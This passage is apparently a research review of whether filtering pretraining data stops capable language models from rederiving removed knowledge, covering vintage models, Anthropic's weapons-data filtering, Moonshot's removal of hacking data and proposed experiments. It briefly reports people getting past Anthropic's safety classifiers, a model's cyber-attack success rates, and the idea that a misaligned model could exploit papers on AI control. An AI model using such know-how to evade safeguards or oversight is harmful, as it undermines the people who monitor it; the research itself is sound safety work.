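Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report the most careful check so far in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, then tested it and four other vintage models on 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the answers. The table uses the looser of two standards, under which an answer passes if it adds some correct and specific information that wasn't in the question. The table leaves out two smaller models that could recall almost nothing.

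| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, tuned for conversation | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-1900, tuned for conversation | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The leakage looks tiny, but the models also do poorly on events from before their cutoff dates. GPT-1900 seems to have the least leakage, yet it gave useful answers about fewer than one in seven events from before 1900. The last column roughly adjusts for this by comparing each model's results on later events with its results on earlier ones. By that measure, the three models are much more alike. The column is only a guide, because it rests on fewer than ten later events for each model, and some of those answers may be good guesses.

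Training a model to answer questions can also reveal leaks. Before its conversational training, talkie passed the test for 8.8% of earlier events and 0.3% of later ones. Afterwards, it passed for 53.3% and 0.9%. Most of the increase probably reflects knowledge that the model already had but couldn't express. A researcher who checked the model only before this training would have missed some of the leaks. However, the training may also have added some, because Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it.

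Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern knowledge out of TypewriterLM's example answers, which use only words from the historical passage they come from, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". GPT-1900's conversational version, however, learned from answers that modern models wrote without that restriction. If the examples in Hla's physics training came from a similar source, they could also have introduced modern physics.

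They also traced two leaks to long-running series. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. These facts appear in a series about American minerals that began in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library can date every volume in a series by the year of the first, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter.

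Scientific journals are also long-running series, so the fault is most likely to let in the kind of text that would ruin a test of scientific rediscovery. Talkie draws on the same collection of Harvard library books, though its developers also ran a classifier to detect anachronistic wording. A history quiz wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model trained on a paper about quantum theory could still fail questions about the Civil Rights Act.

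A few pages of newer text in the training data probably do little harm in models of this size, but Luo and colleagues expect such leakage to become a bigger problem with scale. It would then be hardest to tell whether the models most likely to rediscover something had worked it out or learned it from leaked text.

Even if filtering removed all later text, it would leave what Evans calls a "shadow of the future", because libraries keep and scan the works that later generations care about. A vintage model is therefore trained on a collection that those generations have already partly sorted, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to find the important papers among many that led nowhere.

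### From small old models to large new ones

The largest vintage models are about as capable as ordinary models from 2019. Luo and colleagues found that the vintage model talkie scored 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters, scored 65.9%.

Part of that difference comes from the wording of the test. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday life in the style of about 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The gap between them narrowed from 30 points to 14, but talkie's score barely changed.

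Vintage models do better still on questions about the period their training texts cover. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. One test checked which of several answers a model assigned the highest probability. On the knowledge and inference questions, talkie chose correctly 44.0% of the time, against 34.1% for its web-trained twin. But when models had to write their own answers, the vintage ones could not compete with commercial models. Making a discovery requires producing an answer, which is harder than recognising a good one.

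The forecast is about models that reason well, and nobody has trained a vintage model that does. GPT-1900 comes closest, but its prompt, reasoning and answer together have to fit into 2,048 tokens, or about three pages. We would expect it to fail to invent quantum theory whether or not a frontier model could, so its failure is very weak evidence about the forecast. A success would be much stronger evidence, because a model that reasons better should do at least as well with the same material.

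Vintage models also lack far more knowledge than a filtered frontier model would. Talkie is missing everything written since 1930, including all of computer science and molecular biology. A developer who filters out dangerous virology leaves the rest of modern biology in place, so the model has much less to work out. For this reason too, the poor results of vintage models probably understate what a strong filtered model could work out.

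More data would help, but only so much old text exists. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Evans estimates that a leading model needs perhaps 50 trillion words. He suggests having a vintage model paraphrase its training texts to produce more, or choosing a later cutoff. He argues that with a 1990 cutoff, most of the scientific papers and encyclopedias that matter for invention would be available, and the main thing missing would be the casual conversation people now post online.

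A later cutoff would make the tested models more like the ones the forecast is about. The models behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 had all of published mathematics to build on. A strong reasoning model with a cutoff of 1990 would lack three decades of intermediate results, and researchers could give the same problems to an otherwise identical model trained on those results.

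## What happened when developers removed knowledge from strong models

The forecast is about models far more capable than those in most filtering experiments. Only a few developers can afford to test it on such models, and they have published little. Anthropic described one experiment in detail and later explained briefly why it decided against filtering out material on chemical and biological weapons. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published a single comparison for one released model.

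### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described an attempt at Anthropic to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. To recognise such text, they tried several classifiers, from a simple list of dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules about what to flag. They scored most of the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. They used the smaller model because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set.

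Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents from the real training data, so they calculated these scores on documents written by language models. The scores did not predict well how the filters would work in training. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier, the filter stopped working, and the trained models did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

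They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of error of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would earn:

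$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

As a share of total accuracy, the drop is less than 9%. Subtracting the guesses is reasonable, since no filter can stop a model from guessing correctly. But it means dividing by a small number, which makes the result imprecise. If the two margins of error are independent, the reduction could be from about 28% to 39%.

The bigger problem is that even the unfiltered model knew little. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in 100 and the filtered one about 8. Neither would be much use to an attacker. The experiment shows that a filter requiring fairly little compute can remove some weapons knowledge from a weak model without significantly reducing its general knowledge or its performance in science and coding.

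Chen and colleagues report this result only for a "medium" model size, so it doesn't show what the same filter would do to a strong model. If an unfiltered model scored 85%, a 33% reduction would leave the filtered one at 65%, which is still a lot of knowledge. The reduction could be smaller if a strong model learned more from the documents the filter missed, or larger if the trend from the scaling experiments continued. They left it to future work to test how much of the lost ability further training or documents in the prompt would restore.

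### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 three months earlier, in May 2025. It was the company's first model with its ASL-3 protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

In a later online discussion, one participant wrote that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text out of Opus 4's training data in the hope of keeping the model below this level. Anthropic's accounts of its safeguards neither confirm this nor rule it out. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists monitoring, classifiers that check conversations, vetting of trusted users and rewards for people who report ways around the defences. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*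 (2025) lists much the same measures against misuse. Neither list includes filtering the pretraining data. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" but describes them only in general terms.

The test results are consistent with a filter but don't show that one was used. In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic reports "mixed performance" on dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions, compared with 18 for each of two earlier Claude models, but it improved at using tools and at long tasks in virology. We would expect this pattern if a developer had removed weapons knowledge from an otherwise stronger model. However, the difference is only one question, and Anthropic considers the test unreliable because it depends on human graders.

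Opus 4 also gave people more help than its predecessors did. Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%. That is about 2.5 times as high, close to the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk. The ratio for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was about 1.5. Participants could use the model's research tools, so the trial measured its searching and reasoning as well as its stored knowledge. If Anthropic did filter the training data, the filter was not enough to keep the model well below the limit.

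### Why Anthropic decided against filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company did not think filtering was the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged the appeal of a model with no dangerous knowledge to extract, but gave several reasons against filtering, some based on results and others on expectations.

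| Wei's claim | Type of claim |
|---|---|
| Removing only text directly about these weapons had "relatively small effects" on what models could do | Finding, without figures |
| Removing a broader range of text had mixed results | Finding, without figures |
| Anthropic also tried to filter data connected with models doing their own research, but this gave too little assurance | Judgment about something it tried |
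| Effective filtering would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry | Prediction |
| The reduction in risk might not be worth the loss to beneficial science | Judgment about costs and benefits |
| Filtering will protect less as models use tools to do their own research | Prediction |

The first finding is consistent with the small drop that Chen and colleagues measured, although Wei did not say which models or tests he had in mind. He also did not compare weaker and stronger models, so his account does not show whether filtering became less effective as Claude improved or never had much effect.

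Wei's prediction supports only the part of the forecast about looking things up. His account includes no evidence that a filtered Claude model had rederived the knowledge the filter removed.

Readers noticed that Chen and colleagues had sounded much more positive only months earlier. One suggested that stronger models generalise better and can infer the missing knowledge from what they still know. Another thought Anthropic had more likely turned to cheaper methods, since it seemed unlikely to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale so quickly. Wei's post has too little detail to decide between these explanations.

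Wei favoured Constitutional Classifiers over filtering. These are language models that read users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous exchanges. They can catch dangerous material even if it came from a search. Anthropic reports training a new classifier against newly discovered attacks in 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two of testing, whereas fixing a pretraining filter may require retraining the model.

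Classifiers can fail too. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 people who got past the defences on the first question got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work.

One reader generalized Wei's position, arguing that developers need monitoring anyway because even a perfect filter can't stop a model from searching, and that good enough monitoring makes the filter unnecessary. That conclusion follows only if the monitoring is nearly perfect. Suppose monitoring stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and filtering makes the model half as likely to help with the one that gets through. The filter then halves the remaining risk. Its value depends on whether it still makes that difference when the model can search, and neither Wei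 nor Chen and colleagues has published measurements of this.

Wei limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He thought filtering might be worthwhile for subjects with few legitimate uses, or for papers about how developers control AI systems, which a misaligned model could exploit.

### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, whose own filtering experiments on small open-weight models had gone well, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind for or against filtering. He asked:

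- How much dangerous ability did the filtered models lose, and how much neighbouring useful knowledge, compared with an unfiltered model?
- Did Anthropic use a simple list of blocked terms or a filter with several stages?
- If useful knowledge suffered, did Anthropic try to restore it with further training on safe text?
- Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects?
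- Were the tests like textbook questions, or did experts design realistic tasks for models to carry out as agents?
- Did Anthropic run these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

If developers replace filtered documents with ordinary web text, the model reads less biology overall and may get worse at harmless biology for that reason alone. O'Brien said his team had replaced the flagged documents with extra general biology, which avoided most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer who skips this step could overestimate how much useful science a model has to lose through filtering.

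Chen and colleagues' experiment provides partial answers. They used a trained classifier rather than a list of terms to select documents for removal, and found that adding a list brought no consistent improvement. They replaced the removed documents with others from a general pool, and do not mention choosing biology documents as replacements. Their tests were mostly multiple-choice questions. But these answers may not apply if Wei was describing later experiments on stronger models.

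O'Brien agreed that simple filters would struggle to remove dangerous knowledge precisely, but thought nobody yet knew how precise a better filter could be. His team's filter had brought 7-billion-parameter models' scores on WMDP close to chance without noticeably lowering their scores on college-level biology. He acknowledged that multiple-choice tests have many limitations, but took the result as a sign that a model could keep a student's understanding of biology while losing dangerous abilities.

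He also proposed a way to reduce the harm to science. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data, then make two versions of it. The general version, for more than 99% of users, might know biology up to the first year of a PhD. The other would be trained further on the removed text and be available only to registered users, such as biologists.

O'Brien's proposal would address Wei's concern about beneficial research, provided the developer can tell biologists from impostors. It would not address Wei's concern about tools, because the general version could still read dangerous text that it found. Anthropic already does something similar by exempting some vetted users from its classifiers, but all of its users share a model that contains the knowledge, so someone who defeats the classifier or steals the weights gets the knowledge. Under O'Brien's proposal, they would have to steal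 the specialist version.

O'Brien's strongest case was for open-weight models. Wei could weigh filtering against classifiers because Anthropic runs Claude on servers it controls. Someone who downloads a model can run it without any monitoring and easily train away its refusals. O'Brien argued that little then stops an attacker from extracting dangerous knowledge in the weights, so developers still need ways to keep it out. Wei's reasons for rejecting filtering in Claude therefore don't apply directly to open-weight models, although the problem with search tools does.

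The two disagreed less about the long run, since O'Brien himself wrote in autumn 2026 that filtering would not hold up as models improve. In his reply, he compared filtering to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, a simple method that many people dismissed early and that may not scale but deserves more study. He said the research groups EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to measure how the effect of filtering changes with model size but lacked the computing power. He hoped they could start in the second half of 2026, and said he would be delighted if Anthropic published such a study first.

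OpenAI had already filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025. It used filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful text, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It does not appear to have published a comparison with the same models trained on unfiltered data, so we can't tell how much difference the filtering made.

### Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

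Moonshot did publish a comparison of this kind in October 2026, for a much stronger model and a different subject. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight and has a base of about 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, it is a version of Kimi K3 trained with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

As this training progressed, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

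Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as Linux and Node.js. For each one, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. The table gives Moonshot's results, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

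| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

The version that kept the security data scored 57.2 points higher than K3. Removing the data reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

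The removal looks somewhat more effective if we estimate success on a single attempt instead of within three. The model solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts before the removal and 81.0% after it. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, its success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from 54% to 43%. K3's would be 13%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty. The removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

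Moonshot did not repeat K3's original pretraining, so K3.1 Pro still has whatever K3 learned about security at that stage. In Anthropic's comparison, by contrast, the filtered models never saw the removed text. A developer who filtered security material out of pretraining as well might see a larger drop.

The effect may have been so small because the model already knew enough from pretraining, because the filter missed relevant material, or because the model worked out how to attack the programs from its general coding skill, as the strong form of the forecast predicts. The last explanation is plausible because exploits are quick to test, and much of the work is reading code and finding out why it fails. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so the model needed less prior knowledge.

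A single comparison can't separate these explanations, and without the same removal in a weaker model it can't show a trend either.

K3.1 Pro was still good at general coding after the removal. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. These results don't show how much coding ability the removal took away, because they compare the released model with other models and not with the version that kept the security data.

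AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless. According to Maier, Moonshot said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

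### Independent tests of the Kimi models

The exploit test is Moonshot's own, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the comparison. Government researchers have tested both K3 and K3.1 Pro in other ways.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed K3 using tests that included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Moonshot reported a similar score for K3, 33.3%, but on a different test, so the match may be a coincidence. The assessment supports the claim that K3 was well behind the frontier before the additional training.

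AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers the newer model, which the institute tested on three cyber ranges, or simulated company networks for practising attacks. Claude Mythos 5 was at the frontier of closed models in June 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
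|---|---|---|
| Small company, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Similar network, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no planted weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. With so few attempts, the institute could not rule out modest differences between the models. Its tests also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

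These results fit Moonshot's stated aim, because stronger closed models existed by then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the hardest network in every completed run. But the results also show that the removal gave little protection in absolute terms. The institute had estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, and K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5. Without a test of the version that kept the security data, nobody can tell whether removing that data lengthened the lag.

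The institute did not test exploit development, the skill Moonshot measured. It also used the model through Moonshot's online service rather than from downloaded weights. No one appears to have published a test in which they retrained those weights on the security material Moonshot left out. An attacker may have little reason to try, since the released model already solves most of Moonshot's tasks and DeepSeek's open model scored higher without any retraining.

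## How to measure rederivation as models improve

Moonshot's comparison did not show whether K3.1 Pro had rederived the missing security knowledge. An experiment that detects rederivation has to rule out memory and leaked text, then show how the result changes as models get stronger.

Such an experiment would start with pairs of models at several sizes, identical except that one was trained on filtered data. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of size, the researchers would copy each model and train only one of the copies to reason at length. They would have to filter the data for this training too, or the models might learn the removed subject from it. They would then test every copy at several limits on thinking time, with and without tools. The removed subject should be harmless, so that they can publish everything, and its answers should be known and easy to check.

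Researchers need to treat reasoning effort as a separate variable from model strength, because more effort doesn't always help. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) had AI agents retrace the research behind 30 neuroscience papers, choosing what to study next and drawing conclusions from the results. GPT-5's conclusions scored 0.295 at low effort, 0.290 at medium and 0.272 at high. If researchers tested weak models at low effort and strong ones at high effort, they couldn't tell whether model strength or effort had changed the scores.

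### What can pass for rederivation

Even after filtering, a model's training text may still contain the answer, because searches for names, formulas and paraphrases find only wording that researchers thought to look for. Yang would also question the model about indirect consequences of the removed result, look for traces of it in the model's internal activity, and check whether a little retraining brings it back. A success would count as rederivation only if these tests found no trace of the result.

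The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also leak information about the removed subject. It gives common words their own tokens, so a tokenizer built from unfiltered text may include tokens for the subject's technical terms. In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) trained a series of models on text ending in different years and built a new tokenizer for each model to avoid this leak.

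Thinking also helps a model remember facts, which is easy to mistake for working them out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed the model the article up to just before the fact and had it supply the rest without thinking. They then asked about the fact in other ways. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not otherwise recall, and at most 20% of those it had apparently not stored. This completion test would also make a good leak test, because a filtered model that can complete a removed passage without thinking has probably read the fact somewhere.

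Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that part of the benefit of thinking does not depend on what the model writes. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Most of the remaining benefit came from the model listing related facts, which helped it recall the answer. The same substitution would be useful in a rederivation test, since a model that derives its answers instead of recalling them should lose most of its improvement when filler replaces the derivation.

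Gekhman and colleagues also found that thinking helped the less capable models more. So in an unlearning experiment, weaker models might seem better at rederivation when they were only recovering residual knowledge.

As a more direct control, the researchers could add random four-digit catalogue numbers to documents in the forget domain before filtering. The twin can learn these numbers, but the filtered model can't deduce them and has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing one correctly. If thinking improves the filtered model's answers both to derivable questions and to questions about the numbers, some of the documents got through the filter.

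A model can also write a convincing derivation of an answer it already remembers. One warning sign is a fact that appears in the reasoning without a source. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) counted such facts while models navigated between linked pages about real people and places. When the models could see only the links, 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's mentioned something that had not appeared on any page they had visited. Researchers could also change a number halfway through a derivation and have the model continue. If the final answer stays the same when it should change, the model did not get it from the derivation.

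Finally, some correct answers are guesses. If guessing succeeds with probability $g$ and the model scores $p$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

A score of 40% on four-choice questions therefore becomes 20%. For open questions, nobody knows the guessing rate $g$ in advance. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) estimated it by asking about one item and checking how often the model gave the answer that was correct for a different item. This detects a model that gives the same few answers to every question.

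### Ways to create the missing knowledge

Researchers have created gaps in models' knowledge in four main ways, each with its own weakness.

| Design | What it tests | What can confuse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Date cutoff | Discoveries that people really made later | Little text, and much else missing besides the discovery |
| Invented world | Use of facts no model has seen | Reading skill, if the facts are arbitrary |
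| Removed theorem, algorithm or programming language | Rebuilding one known result | Residual knowledge, damage from unlearning, and arbitrary conventions |
| Scattered evidence | Inference from many indirect clues | Clues that are far more concentrated than in ordinary text |

Vintage models lack far more than one subject, but later and more closely spaced cutoffs would reduce this problem. Gebhart and Funk trained 13 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. Their models turn documents into lists of numbers and can't write answers, so they can't take a rederivation test. With a similar series of models that can write, researchers could test two models on the same discovery, one with a cutoff just before it and one with a cutoff just after. Cui found that agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended, which suggests that they partly remembered the older ones. But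 the newer papers may just have been harder, and testing two such models on the same papers would settle whether difficulty explains the gap.

Gu and colleagues wrote two matching sets of 6,290 linked documents, one about real people and places and the other about an invented world made by changing the names. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, became Caleb Ardent. Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and almost zero on the same questions about the invented one. A single search for relevant documents raised both scores but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap was narrower than it had been without documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models may therefore gain more from tools and reasoning together than from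 either alone, so an experiment should test every combination.

No one can deduce where Caleb Ardent was born, so this design mainly tests how well a model finds and reads documents. To test derivation, an invented world needs its own laws. Suppose its documents state that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, but never mention how long planets take to orbit. For a circular orbit of radius $r$ and speed $v$, with $k$ a constant,

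$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{k}{r^3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{orbital period} = \frac{2\pi r}{v} = \frac{2\pi r^2}{\sqrt{k}}$$

In the invented world, a planet twice as far out takes four times as long to orbit. The real figure is about 2.8 times, so a model that answers 2.8 is recalling real astronomy. The value of $k$ could serve as an arbitrary fact, since it can't be worked out by reasoning.

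### Removing one result

Yang suggested removing the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to search for a phrase in a text. Zhao and colleagues later did so using unlearning, and none of their three models recovered it without help. The small reasoning model succeeded in 16% of trials with a general hint and in 56% with step-by-step instructions. These graded hints are worth copying because they show how much of the idea a model lacks, even when it never succeeds alone.

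However, Zhao and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the algorithms. On another algorithm, the non-reasoning model, when given step-by-step hints, succeeded in 0.8% of trials before unlearning and 37.5% after. Unlearning had evidently changed more than the model's knowledge of the algorithm.

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch and leaving out the number zero. They trained a 124-million-parameter model first on English text without numerals or mathematical symbols, then on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The symbol 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10. The model did not learn to solve test sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0, and neither did a model trained on unfiltered English or one with no English training.

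Given 64 example sums involving zero, the model trained on filtered English got more than 60% of the test right, and given 1,024 it got more than 90%. A model without English training needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. The English training helped the model learn zero from fewer examples, but did not let it discover zero on its own.

Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. The model did best without digits from the middle of the range and worst without zero or nine. So zero was hard partly because it is at the end of the range, not only because it is a new idea. An experiment that removed only zero would not have shown this.

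The result is weak evidence about strong models, because the models tested were about the size of a 2019 model and had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. The task also depends partly on convention, since a correct answer requires assuming that the 0 in 10 means the same thing when it stands alone. A test that uses a removed programming language depends even more on convention, as the test of the vintage models on Python did.

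### Hidden facts from scattered evidence

A filter might remove every statement of a fact but leave clues to it in thousands of documents. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can combine such clues during training. They gave five cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each city. Each statement gave the distance or direction from the hidden city to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none was enough to identify the hidden city by itself. The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the clues in the prompt instead of training on them. In both tests, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average after training, but essentially failed when the clues were in the prompt.

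They also trained models on the results of coin flips. To tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, a model has to combine at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probability it gave to each answer, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models did. Its average error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5.

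That is weak evidence of a trend, because it compares two models, both now far behind the frontier, and OpenAI had not disclosed how they differed. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, since the clues would be more complex and mixed in with irrelevant documents.

Later work has found the same ability in other forms. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models that, after training on examples of insecure code, could state that the code they write is insecure. It also describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and began to behave as if it were living in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. Most of these findings concern how a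 model behaves, and none involves a scientific result that someone had filtered out of the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers choose the mathematics of knots as the forget domain. The derivable questions are about facts such as the smallest number of crossings needed to draw a given knot. The arbitrary questions are about random catalogue numbers that the researchers added to documents about knots. Each set has 400 open-ended questions whose answers are hard to guess.

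The researchers pretrain a filtered model and a twin at 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion parameters, which takes eight training runs. Training a copy of each to reason gives 16 models. With three limits on thinking (none, 1,000 tokens and 10,000 tokens) and tools either on or off, there are 96 conditions. Because compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, the largest pair uses about 89% of the pretraining compute. The smaller runs use so little that the researchers can repeat them to see how much the results vary by chance.

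Let $A_0$ be the filtered model's score without thinking, $A_T$ its score with a thinking limit of $T$ tokens, and $U_T$ the twin's score with the same limit. Then

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{A_T - A_0}{U_T - A_0}$$

The share is 0 if thinking doesn't help and 1 if it brings the filtered model level with its twin. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure for supplied text. It compares how much a model gains from evidence inside a long document with how much it gains from the evidence alone.

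The table gives invented scores on the derivable questions, in percent, for the reasoning models without tools.

| Parameters | Filtered, no thinking | Filtered, 1,000 tokens | Filtered, 10,000 tokens | Twin, no thinking | Twin, 10,000 tokens | Share closed by 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 9% |
| 3 billion | 4 | 7 | 10 | 32 | 40 | 17% |
| 10 billion | 7 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 57 | 36% |
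| 30 billion | 10 | 28 | 46 | 55 | 70 | 60% |

When the models answer without thinking, the gap between the two models in each pair widens with size, from 18 points to 45. With 10,000 tokens of thinking, it grows from 20 points to 32 and then falls to 24 in the largest models. Researchers could therefore measure correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. They would conclude that filtering becomes more effective with size if they measured only loss or immediate answers, as in the experiments behind the compute slowdown, and less effective if they tested only the two largest pairs with long thinking.

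These results would support the strong form of the forecast if the filtered models also stayed near zero on the catalogue numbers and lost most of their improvement when filler replaced their reasoning. To attribute the improvement to reasoning and not just size, the researchers would need to check the results for the copies without reasoning training. If the 30-billion-parameter copy closed only 15% of the gap when it reasoned step by step, most of the 60% would be due to the reasoning training.

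Suppose the largest filtered model scored only 16% with long thinking, while its twin still scored 70%. The share closed would be 10%, about the same as in the smallest model, and the gap would be 54 points. If the sizes in between showed the same pattern, that would refute the strong form for this subject and range of sizes. It would not refute the weak form, because the filtered model's score would still have risen from 4% to 16%.

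If the filtered models improved as much on catalogue numbers as on derivable questions, the researchers would have found a leak, and they couldn't use the experiment to test the forecast until they fixed the leak. They should run this check with search switched off, since a model that can search might look the numbers up. They can safely leave on a tool that only runs code, which would show how much it helps models to be able to check their work easily.

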